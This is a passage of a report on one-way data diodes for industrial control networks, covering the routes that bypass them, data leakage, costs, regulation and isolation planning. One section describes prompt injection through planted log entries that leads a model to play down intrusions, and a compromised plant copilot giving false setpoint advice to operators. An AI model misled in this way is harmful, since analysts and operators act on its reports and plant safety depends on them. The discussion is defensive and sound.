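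A diode on the historian's link does not block attacks through a separate VPN. Waterfall itself sells a remote-access product called Secure Bypass, which its *Technology and Products* describes as being for "trusted insiders". A connection open for four hours a month exposes the plant about 0.5% of the time. Such limited exposure stops most intruders who look for open connections at random, but not one who already controls the supplier's computer and waits for the next session.

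Ginter describes a safer arrangement for a company with several sites. Engineers at a central office use a dedicated network with two-way access to the plants, and that network's only outside connection is one-way. The boundary then surrounds the central office too, so the company has to protect every laptop there as if it were in the control room.

A one-way boundary does not protect wireless links within the control system. The January 2026 principles from NCSC, CISA and ASD's ACSC note that radio signals travel beyond the site, so fences and locked doors can't protect them. In 2000, a contractor's former employee used radio equipment to send commands to sewage pumping stations in Maroochy Shire, Australia. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers. A diode between the control room and the business network would not have stopped the attack, because the radio link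 was part of the control system.

**Shared equipment.** An intruder can bypass a one-way boundary through a machine that serves the networks on both sides. July 2026 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC on isolating vital systems requires that a physically separate control network share no switches, routers or computers with other networks. Its list of common dependencies includes storage, backup services and login services. For example, if the plant's historian and an office file server run as virtual machines on one physical computer, an intruder who takes over that computer controls both, even if the network drawing shows two servers with a diode between them.

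The agencies also want less critical networks to have no control over backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies. An intruder in the business network who can switch off the control room's power can disrupt the plant without sending a command to the furnace.

### Portable media, insiders and equipment already inside

OT Security Notes' *Secure Media Handling* (2026) ranks removable media among the most significant ways into industrial networks. Its main example is Stuxnet, malware that spread on USB drives. It reached a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and changed the speed of the centrifuges there while showing operators normal readings it had recorded earlier.

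Tighter network boundaries can make this risk worse. The July guidance warns that an isolated site relies more on removable media, and that the machine that scans those media for malware may stop getting updates. The controls on approved transfers described earlier still help, but they don't stop someone from plugging in an unapproved laptop. Help Net Security's *Best practice methodology for industrial network security* (2018) describes SEC-OT, Ginter's approach to this problem. Sites physically block unused ports, and software reports any attempt to connect an outside laptop. Security staff then contact the person and fill in a "near miss" report with them, as a factory would if someone dropped a tool and it hit nobody.

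The same article concedes that there are "no silver bullets" against insiders. An operator authorized to change the furnace's set point can do harm without getting past the diode. SEC-OT relies on background checks, detailed audit records and video surveillance, which mostly deter people or help to identify them afterwards. A plant can also limit the damage beforehand by splitting authority, so that nobody who can change the control program can also change the safety trip. At Maroochy, the attacker no longer worked for the contractor but still had the knowledge and equipment to operate the system.

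Some equipment is compromised before the plant installs it. In 2014, researchers found that attackers had put malware into software installers on the websites of several industrial suppliers. The January principles also warn about hidden or undocumented devices in supplied products. A controller cabinet might contain a cellular modem that the supplier added for maintenance and left off the drawings. That modem would bypass the diode from the day of delivery.

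Malware with no connection except an outward diode gets no new instructions, but Stuxnet shows that it may not need any.

### What outgoing data reveals

A diode that points out of the plant protects the controllers, but malware inside can still use it to send out what it finds. Even without malware, the ordinary export may be useful to an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, Dragos found that several state-aligned groups began mapping control loops in 2025. The groups identified engineering workstations and collected configuration and alarm files to learn how to interfere with the physical process.

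A replica historian may hold much of this information. If it includes alarm limits, an intruder can work out how far the furnace temperature could rise before anyone noticed. A year of readings also shows how quickly the oil heats up and at which hours staff respond slowly. The intruder can't act on that knowledge through the diode, but it would make an infected laptop or a dishonest employee much more dangerous.

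AI adds to this risk because it works better with more data in one place. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan attacks with more targeted engineering effects. A copilot with access to the replica, the maintenance manuals and the control diagrams would let an intruder ask for the furnace's weak points in plain English. The plant can reduce the harm by keeping engineering documents in a separate store and giving the copilot only those its users need. Exporting every process tag, as suggested earlier, improves the copilot's answers but also exposes more data if someone breaks in.

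### False data and the AI's host

The gateway copies false readings along with true ones. If malware inside the plant falsifies the furnace temperature, the replica stores the false value with a fresh timestamp, and the heartbeat counter keeps running as usual. An AI reading a replica of the centrifuge data during the Stuxnet attack would probably have reported that the centrifuges were working normally.

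Software outside the plant can sometimes catch this by comparing readings that depend on each other. Suppose the furnace heats oil from 210 °C to 360 °C, a rise of 150 degrees. If the fuel flow goes up by 10% and the oil flow and efficiency stay the same, the rise should grow to about 165 degrees. If the outlet temperature stays at 360 °C, something is wrong with the furnace or the data. The check fails if the malware also falsifies the fuel flow to match.

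Data sent through the gateway can also carry an attack on the computer that receives it. The threats in Waterfall's security target include a user on the sending network who compromises a machine on the receiving side. Waterfall Security argues that one-way flow blocks most such attacks, because most of them need replies from the target. But the worm at Davis-Besse spread without replies, in single 376-byte packets over UDP, the protocol that diode software also uses.

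A gateway that copies servers would not normally pass such a packet on, because its agents extract the plant's data and send it in their own format. But this protection depends on software that filters or transforms the outgoing data. Waterfall requires the site to do this and says its own agents do it, but leaves the filtering out of the evaluation. Waterfall also tells its customers that any channel that carries information can carry an attack, and that includes the channel to the AI.

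Prompt injection can do harm even if the language model has no tools. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes attacks in which planted log entries can lead a model to play down an intrusion, so that its summary misleads a human analyst. The survey *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) warns that corrupted data could make a model misclassify safety-critical faults. However, there is little direct evidence from plants. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) reported that no literature directly discussed targeted injection attacks on industrial documents.

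Giving the model less to decide can limit the effect of planted text. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that GE Vernova deployed at two gas power plants. One prototype used a model to reconstruct the control logic from PDF printouts, and another let a model plan its own searches. Both added avoidable uncertainty and cost. In the final design, fixed software searches a map of the control logic built from the control system's own export. The model explains the evidence the software finds, and interprets questions only when the software can't classify them. Planted text could still distort the explanation, but it would have much less influence over which data the assistant retrieves.

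If an intruder takes over the copilot's server through a malicious email or a software flaw, the intruder can read what the copilot reads, change its answers and attack other computers in the business network. But the intruder can't send a command through the diode, so the furnace keeps running under its own controllers while IT staff wipe the server and reinstall the software. They also need to find out which answers the intruder may have changed, which requires logs of the copilot's inputs and outputs stored where the intruder couldn't alter them.

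Even with a one-way boundary, the intruder can still affect the furnace through its staff. If the copilot says that the outlet sensor reads 8 °C too low and recommends a lower set point to compensate, an operator may enter the new value, and the controller will accept it as a valid command from an authorised person. This can happen without an attacker. Fu and Gabriel warn that an assistant can mislead incident response by naming the wrong cause. Human advisers, such as outside specialists who watch copies of plant screens and telephone the staff, can also mislead operators. CISA recommends putting AI recommendations through the plant's existing change management process and training staff to check them with other sensors or their own senses. A handheld thermometer works well for the furnace because the copilot can't influence its reading. Fixed limits in the controller help even when the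 operator believes the advice.

### "Physically impossible"

Waterfall Security advertises that "inbound cyber attacks are physically impossible through the Unidirectional Gateway hardware". This is a fair description of an optical diode, as long as it is read as covering only attacks through the gateway itself. OPSWAT's *Learn More about Benny Czarny's Book Cybersecurity Upside Down* limits its claim in a similar way, saying that data can't travel back "through that same connection".

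Other statements on Waterfall's page go too far. Under a heading about eliminating entire classes of attack, it promises "No malware. No remote compromise. No human error." The details below limit the last promise to errors at the boundary, but a manager who reads only the headline could conclude that the plant no longer needs to check USB sticks. The page also offers "the benefits of the cloud, without the risks", but the risks to confidentiality and from misleading data remain. It cites Common Criteria certification as proof that attacks can't pass through the gateway, without mentioning the three assumptions about the site.

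Vendors reply that they never claimed to stop everything. In *Unidirectional Gateways*, Ginter (2013) promised "absolute protection" only from network attacks that originate on external networks. SEC-OT treats laptops, removable media, new computers and insiders as separate "offline" problems with their own controls. It also starts with an inventory of every flow of information into the site, because each could carry an attack.

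This reply is largely convincing. Someone on another continent can try a stolen password at hundreds of plants in an afternoon, but an attacker who needs an infected laptop or a willing employee usually has to work on one plant at a time. Removing remote attacks is therefore very useful even if other routes remain. But the benefit depends on the plant giving up its other remote connections, and a company that sells both a diode and a bypass should make that clear to its customers. The buyer can ask the supplier to put the narrow claim in the contract and list the site conditions it depends on.

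### Showing that the boundary is complete

Only the owner can show that no connection bypasses the diode, and no single check is enough to show it. Dragos found poor separation between business and control networks in 81% of its assessments, so an owner who has never looked for a bypass should expect to find one.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of connections | Links that someone remembers or has paid for | Links that nobody recorded |
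| Physical inspection | Extra cables, modems, a rewired fibre | Virtual machines that share a computer, parts hidden inside equipment |
| Reachability tests | Network paths that work during the test | Links that are switched off, USB sticks |
| Routing checks | Routers that know a way between the networks | One computer connected to both networks |
| Change control | New connections that staff ask for | Connections that people make without asking |

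CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to keep an inventory of every connection between vital systems and anything else, including business systems, suppliers' remote access, cloud services and other utilities. Each entry should name the owners of the systems at both ends, any outside provider, and the kind of information that flows between them. Telephone and internet bills are a useful cross-check because they may list forgotten lines. The plant should also list routes that aren't network links, such as maintenance laptops and deliveries of new computers.

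Staff can physically inspect the plant with walkdowns like those at nuclear plants, looking for wireless adapters and undocumented modems. The gateway's design can make this easier. In the WF-600, a metal wall separates the sending and receiving halves, and every connection between them runs across the front panel, where an inspector can see it. The inspector can also compare the part number on the label with the one in the manual. Waterfall recommends powering the two halves from separate grids, so the inspection should include the power cables.

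CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular automatic reachability tests from both the critical and the non-critical networks, with an alert if a test message gets through. An ordinary test sends a message and waits for a reply, so it can miss a path that only carries traffic inward. The plant therefore needs a computer inside the critical network that records any test message that arrives. Test messages should never occur in normal traffic, so that a single one is enough to raise the alarm.

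The tests also have to be frequent. If a supplier's modem is on for two hours a month, a single test at a random time has about a 0.3% chance of catching it. A test every hour would catch it every month, provided the modem gives access to the address being tested. Some old controllers may crash when they receive unexpected messages, so the plant should aim the tests at a computer installed for the purpose.

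A router keeps a table of the networks it can reach and the neighbour that leads to each one. If a router in the control network lists a route to the business network, someone has connected the two or left an old setting in place. Such a route is easy to spot if all control addresses start with one set of numbers and all business addresses with another. The July guidance suggests inspecting the tables at the main junctions, or having routers send a log of every table change to a server that sends an alert when a new route joins the two networks.

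Plant operators can also check from outside which of their systems are exposed to the internet. The January principles advise scanning all of an organisation's public internet addresses, including those it believes are unused, and possibly those of suppliers that provide its connections.

A stronger test is to unplug every link on the inventory, including the diode, and see what still works. If a supplier can still read the turbine's vibration data, the inventory is incomplete. The test also shows whether the control network depends on any office service. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend isolating all vital systems together, because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency. Most plants would do this during a maintenance stop.

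**Change control.** All of these results go out of date when someone adds a cable. After the 2003 worm, Davis-Besse's owner required its network staff to document every external connection to the internal network. The January principles also call for a formal business case before any new connection, and a named senior person who accepts the risk. A plant can set an expiry date on a contractor's temporary link, so that it closes unless someone renews it. The plant should repeat the reachability tests after every network change and after every visit by a supplier who worked on the equipment.

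## What one-way designs cost

A one-way boundary costs money and removes functions that office staff and suppliers may rely on. The equipment can cost about as much as a firewall for a site that only sends out readings from one machine. For a site that replicates a whole historian, it can cost several times more, and the lost functions can cost as much again.

### Prices

Diode makers seldom publish prices, and most available figures come from companies that sell the equipment. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* (2021), a study from a Dutch security network, includes several estimates. In 2012, Owl Cyber Defense estimated that a diode cost between €30,000 and €150,000, depending on the customer's requirements. The Dutch maker Fox-IT put the cheapest certified set-up at €15,000. Interviews for the study suggested that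 building a diode from open-source designs could cost as little as €1,000.

Two American government pages give a figure near the middle of Owl's range. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of Defense Department research programmes, reported that a diode often costs more than $100,000 per connection, and the Department of Energy's *Project Profile* gives the same amount per device. Both pages describe projects by Fend, a company that was developing a cheaper diode. The abstract of Fend's own grant, in inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award*, gives the figure in almost the same words as the Energy Department's page. The number therefore probably came from Fend, which had a reason to make its rivals look expensive.

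SERDP-ESTCP put the price of Fend's device at one-twentieth of that, or about $5,000. OPSWAT now sells the device. OPSWAT's *Data Diodes* gives no price for it, but its payback periods also imply about $5,000. The article gives a payback period of 2.4 years for a site that spends $2,100 a year carrying data out on discs or drives, and half a year for one that spends $10,000. For replacing a firewall, it gives 8.3 years if maintenance costs $600 a year and 2.5 years if it costs $2,000.

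The cheap device does less than a full gateway. SERDP-ESTCP tested it with an Army engineering laboratory and its maker, Fend, so the tests were not independent. The diode sent files and data streams in several common protocols and blocked attempts to send data backwards. But some sites would need extra equipment to convert their data into a supported format, and others would exceed the device's bandwidth. It suits a turbine or a building's heating system better than the example chemical plant's historian.

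Low sales volumes also keep prices up. According to The Hague Security Delta, certification by the French cybersecurity agency costs €20,000 to €30,000 per product. A maker that sells 1,000 units can recover €30,000 by adding €30 to each, but one that sells 20 has to add €1,500. Several people interviewed for the study also blamed high prices on the defence industry, which dominates the market and cares less about price.

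### Servers, licences and staff

The Hague Security Delta reports that installing a diode takes up to two days and that running costs are low. That is plausible for the hardware, which needs no security updates, but the software on each side does need them, and someone has to maintain the export list and resend data after an outage. Nexor's *So, you want to buy a diode* warns of costly rework with cheap diodes and of high maintenance costs when a plant writes its own scripts. Nexor has an interest in this warning because it sells more complete systems, but a plant that depends on one engineer's scripts will have trouble maintaining them when that engineer leaves.

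Many plants also buy duplicate equipment as a backup. OPSWAT describes a utility whose earlier system had no backup, so any downtime could cause data loss and manual work. The utility replaced that system with a pair of gateways.

The table shows estimated ten-year costs for the example plant. It uses $100,000 for each gateway and OPSWAT's highest figures for an industrial firewall, $5,000 to buy and $2,000 a year to maintain. The $72 hourly labour rate also comes from OPSWAT's article. The other amounts, including yearly support at 10% of the gateways' price, are assumptions.

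| Cost over ten years | Diode gateways | Firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Two boundary devices, in case one fails | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Replica historian, with its server and licence | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Servers for the gateway's copying programs | $20,000 | none |
| Engineering (300 hours or 100 hours) | $21,600 | $7,200 |
| Support and updates for the boundary devices | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $481,600 | $97,200 |

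Both columns include a second historian because a DMZ with firewalls needs one too. A supplier's critic who counts the second historian as a cost of the diode is comparing the diode with having no DMZ.

The difference is about $384,000, or $38,000 a year. On money alone, the diode is worth buying if it reduces the yearly chance of a $4 million incident by about one percentage point. Nobody can measure that probability well, so the owner has to judge whether a reduction that large is plausible. For a plant where the worst outcome is a $200,000 loss, the diode would have to prevent one such loss about every five years.

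For a small site that needs only one diode, a $5,000 model is cheaper than a firewall unless the diode needs a lot of upkeep. At OPSWAT's prices, a firewall costs between $9,000 and $25,000 over ten years.

### Functions that stop working

Four functions need a signal to travel inward, and a plant that installs a diode on its only outside link loses all of them.

An engineer outside the plant can't query a controller through a one-way gateway, for example to get ten seconds of fast readings from a sticking valve. Someone at the plant has to collect the readings and send them. This is a minor burden if it happens twice a year, but it is a nuisance during the first months of a new process, when engineers have many unforeseen questions.

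**Remote support.** A turbine supplier can read the data but can't log in to adjust the turbine's controller. Plant staff can make the change with the supplier on the phone, or the supplier can send someone. OPSWAT puts some international trips to collect data at more than $5,000 each. Replacing eight remote sessions a year with visits at $5,000 each would cost $40,000, slightly more than the extra yearly cost of the diode.

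A company with 20 plants may have one team at head office that installs updates, changes passwords and checks backups at all of them. If a one-way design means each plant needs someone on site for one day a month instead, the work takes 240 days a year, which is more than one full-time job. Many companies can't easily fill it. In the *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* survey (Christopher, 2024), run by an American security training company, 46% of respondents cited a shortage of labour as a difficulty in joining old control systems to modern IT.

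**Control from outside.** The same survey asked how plants use cloud services for their control systems. Remote monitoring, which works across a diode, was chosen by 56% of respondents. Another use, remote control through operator displays in the cloud, was chosen by 32%, up from 22% a year earlier, and a diode would block it. A company that buys a diode today may therefore be unable to use remote control if it decides to in three years.

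In the teaching notes *Data Diodes*, Niedermaier (2026) advises against diodes for remote access, for engineering connections, and wherever the cost is out of proportion to the risk. The advice is sound for an individual link, but a plant can put a diode on one link and keep these functions through a two-way connection elsewhere, which it must protect by other means.

### A maintenance assistant loses little

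The example plant's fault-detection model monitors the pump that feeds oil to the furnace. A sensor on the pump takes 10,000 vibration readings a second, and the model compares them with the vibration pattern of a healthy bearing. If it finds signs of wear, it warns an engineer, who orders a new bearing and books the repair.

No step in this sequence requires sending a message to the pump. The wear develops over weeks, so a delay of a few seconds across the gateway makes no difference. At two bytes a reading, one sensor produces 160 kilobits a second and ten produce 1.6 megabits, a small fraction of what a gateway can carry. The plant could therefore send every reading and let the model's developers decide later which ones matter.

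With a one-way design, the assistant can't run tests itself. If it can't tell a worn bearing from a loose mounting, seeing the vibration at a lower pump speed might help, but it has to ask the engineer to arrange that test with the operators. Most plants would want a person to approve the test anyway.

At a site that had no connection before, a diode adds a way to send data out. SERDP-ESTCP describes energy-saving contracts under which engineers collect hard drives from the site, so the data may be six months old when anyone looks at it. A continuous stream through a diode would cost less than one of those trips. OPSWAT reports that a utility sent out turbine monitoring data without modifying its turbines or network switches. OPSWAT is a supplier and chose that example, but it is consistent with the Defense Department's conclusion that diodes suit equipment monitoring.

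### An optimizer cannot work across the boundary

The company also considers an optimizer, software that would reduce the furnace's fuel use. Every five minutes, it would read the temperatures, the fuel flow and the oxygen in the exhaust gas. It would then calculate better settings for the fuel valve and the air damper and write them to the controllers.

If the optimizer runs in the business network, the diode prevents it only from writing the settings, and neither a faster model nor a better gateway can remove that limit.

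The best-known published result for AI that sends settings back to a plant comes from cooling data centres. In 2018, Google and DeepMind described cloud software that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent back new settings, which the local control system checked before using. Google reported that the software cut cooling energy by about 30% on average. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests of a similar method at two other sites.

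A furnace probably offers smaller savings, because in a well-run one most of the fuel's heat already reaches the oil. If the example furnace burns $5 million of fuel a year, a 2% saving would be worth $100,000 a year and a 9% saving would be worth $450,000. Either amount is more than the extra cost of the diode, so a company that sees the optimizer and the diode as alternatives might well choose the optimizer.

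There are several ways to keep some or all of the saving.

| Arrangement | Yearly labour for entering settings | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer outside, operators type in settings every 5 minutes | About $126,000 | 4.8 hours of operators' attention a day |
| Optimizer outside, operators type in settings every hour | About $10,500 | Savings from quick adjustments |
| Optimizer inside the control network | None | The diode's protection against the optimizer's own mistakes |
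| Optimizer outside, with a hardware-checked return path | None | A boundary that is strictly one-way |

The labour figures are based on one minute per entry at $72 an hour. Typing an entry every five minutes would cost more than a 2% saving is worth. The company might not pay extra wages, since the operators are on shift anyway, but the operators would have less time to watch for alarms.

Hourly settings may capture much of the benefit if the furnace's conditions change slowly. Google's experience gives some support for this. Its operators first carried out the AI's recommendations by hand, and they asked for automatic control mainly because the manual work took too much effort. The example plant could try hourly advice for a few months and measure the fuel saved before deciding whether to pay for automatic control.

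If the company wants automatic control, running the optimizer inside the plant network is usually simplest, although staff then have to carry in each new version. The company also has to set limits in the controllers on the settings they accept from the optimizer, since the diode no longer separates the optimizer from the controllers.

### How many plants use diodes

In the 2024 SANS survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had a unidirectional gateway between control systems and higher-risk networks, and another 23% planned to add one. For comparison, 66% had some form of segmentation between those networks. More than 530 people took part in the survey, which the firewall maker Fortinet sponsored.

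Those figures are shares of respondents, not plants, so a company with 50 plants and one diode would count as a user. Some respondents may also have counted software diodes or outbound-only firewall rules. People who answer security surveys also probably work for organisations that take security more seriously than most. The share of industrial sites with an optical diode is therefore probably well below 40%.

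Respondents to the *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (Parsons, 2023) ranked unidirectional gateways second from last in importance for a security programme. They ranked visibility into network traffic, risk assessments and the detection of threats on portable devices highest. This ranking is reasonable for an organisation that doesn't yet know what is on its network, because it can't tell whether a cable bypasses the gateway.

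The Hague Security Delta gives several reasons why companies do without diodes. Diodes are expensive, many companies lack the skills to install them, and many managers think a firewall is good enough. Many potential customers also didn't know what a diode was. At the time of the study, European rules did not require diodes, while network segregation rules had helped create the American market.

The study drew on a few interviews, some with diode sellers, and argued that Dutch companies should make and export more diodes. But its explanation fits the pattern of use. Diodes are most common in defence, nuclear power and other critical infrastructure, where an incident can be very serious and regulators take an interest.

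### Relief under US grid rules

Some electricity companies can recover part of the cost through lighter regulation. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, including the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for cyber security. Many CIP requirements depend on whether outsiders can connect to the protected equipment.

The NERC CIP standards allow two-way connections into a substation's control network through controlled access points, but each connection brings extra duties. *Data Diodes* (Jensen, Coleman and Romansky), a presentation by a diode maker and others on a regional grid body's website, overstates the restriction when it states that NERC CIP "prohibits external connectivity" into that network. It also states that NRC Regulatory Guide 5.71 prohibits connections into a nuclear plant's control network, but that guide is not binding and its 2022 draft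 allowed justified exceptions.

NERC's glossary defines "external routable connectivity" as the ability to reach a protected system from outside its perimeter over a two-way network connection. A diode that only sends data out doesn't provide this. At sites that NERC rates as medium-impact, such as many large substations, several requirements apply only if the site has such connectivity, including rules on staff training, background checks and escorts for visitors. High-impact control centres have to follow those rules with or without a diode.

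If the relief saves 100 hours of work a year at one substation, worth $7,200, it would pay for a $5,000 diode in under a year but take almost 14 years to pay for a $100,000 gateway. A single two-way connection elsewhere at the substation, such as a supplier's remote-access line, could cancel the relief.

An owner should also be cautious about dropping the background checks. A diode stops attackers on the network, but it does nothing about dishonest people with access to the building, whom the checks are meant to catch.

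### Running cut off for three months

Governments have begun asking critical infrastructure operators to prepare to run without outside connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, published in October 2025, asks them to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. The agency expects staff to then do by hand most tasks that automated systems normally perform across the boundary.

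The July 2026 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC includes an example plan for cutting connections in stages. An electricity transmission company would first block remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between control systems and other networks. It would then cut less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally isolate the vital systems completely. The agencies want every operator to be able to reach the last stage.

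A diode can make the intermediate stages less disruptive. If the replica historian depends on a two-way link, it gets no new data after the third stage, so after three months of isolation the maintenance assistant would have only three-month-old data on a bearing. The agencies note that diodes may let some data keep flowing during a long isolation, so the assistant could continue to work.

A plant with a diode has also done some of the preparation for the three-month goal already. It can't get the time or check passwords across the boundary, so it needs its own services for both, and it doesn't rely on an optimizer in the office. An owner who has to meet the goal would have to pay for these things anyway, so they aren't costs of the diode.

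The agencies also warn that a plant can harm its own operations by installing a diode wrongly, for example because the diode drops handshakes, the exchanges that open a network connection. This can affect production if a program inside the plant waits for an answer from outside.

Suppose a bottling line records each finished batch in an order system on the business network and waits for confirmation before starting the next. An engineer replaces the firewall on that link with a bare diode. After the next batch, the line's program can't complete the handshake with the order system, so the line stops even though its equipment still works.

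Gateway software can prevent this by completing the handshake inside the plant, but the line would then start the next batch without knowing whether the order system had recorded the last one, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Before buying a diode, the owner can look for such dependencies by setting the existing firewall to drop all inward traffic for a few hours. Staff should be ready to restore the old rule, and they should run the test during normal production, because a program that only needs an answer at the end of a batch will seem fine during a maintenance stop. The agencies advise operators to get expert help with diodes, which adds to engineering costs.

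Isolation is harder for companies whose equipment is spread over a large area. WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information, comments in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) that many utilities can't completely isolate every site. An unstaffed pumping station may need commands from a control room 30 km away, and a diode that protected the station from the control room would also block those commands. For such links, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend strong encryption on a dedicated device. The utility can still put a diode between the control room and the business network.

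### Spending the money on software controls

The strongest argument against buying a diode is that the same money could do more good elsewhere. The example plant would save $38,000 a year by keeping its firewalls, enough to pay for about ten hours of an engineer's time every week. The engineer could update the firewalls weekly, review their rules, check the logs and close connections that suppliers no longer need. A diode on the historian's link would do nothing for the plant's other links.

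The survey evidence supports spending more on those other links. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports that 22% of 330 respondents had a security incident in their control systems in the past year, and that half of those incidents involved unauthorised access by outsiders. The SANS Institute argues that remote access will remain in use, and that plants should route every connection through a controlled gateway, check the identity of both user and device, record sessions and require approval for sensitive actions. These measures keep the functions that a diode removes, and an attacker with a stolen password would have to get past several of them.

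But plants often fail to install or maintain software controls. In the same 2025 survey, no more than 13% of respondents had fully implemented session recording, real-time approval of sessions, or access controls designed for industrial equipment. The most common obstacle was a lack of time, money or staff, cited by 60%, followed by old systems that don't work with the controls, at 46%. The ten hours a week would protect the example plant only if the company kept paying for them for ten years, including when budgets were tight. A diode bought in the first year keeps blocking inward traffic on its link even if the company later cuts the security team.

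Diode suppliers can also quote the July 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. It calls administrative network controls, such as virtual networks on shared switches and lists of permitted addresses, "minimally effective" at separating vital systems from others. The agencies accept these controls only as a temporary step towards physical or cryptographic isolation. This criticism applies to a plant that separates its office and control networks with switch settings alone. It doesn't show that a well-maintained firewall with separate equipment on each side is a poor choice.

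For the example chemical plant, where an attack could burst a reactor, the diode is worth its price on the historian's link, but the money shouldn't come from the budget for protecting the remaining links. A plant whose worst case is a day's lost production can reasonably choose firewalls and spend the difference on staff. Either plant should start by listing its remote connections, which costs little. In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents had either no formal central inventory of remote access points to their control systems or no inventory at all.
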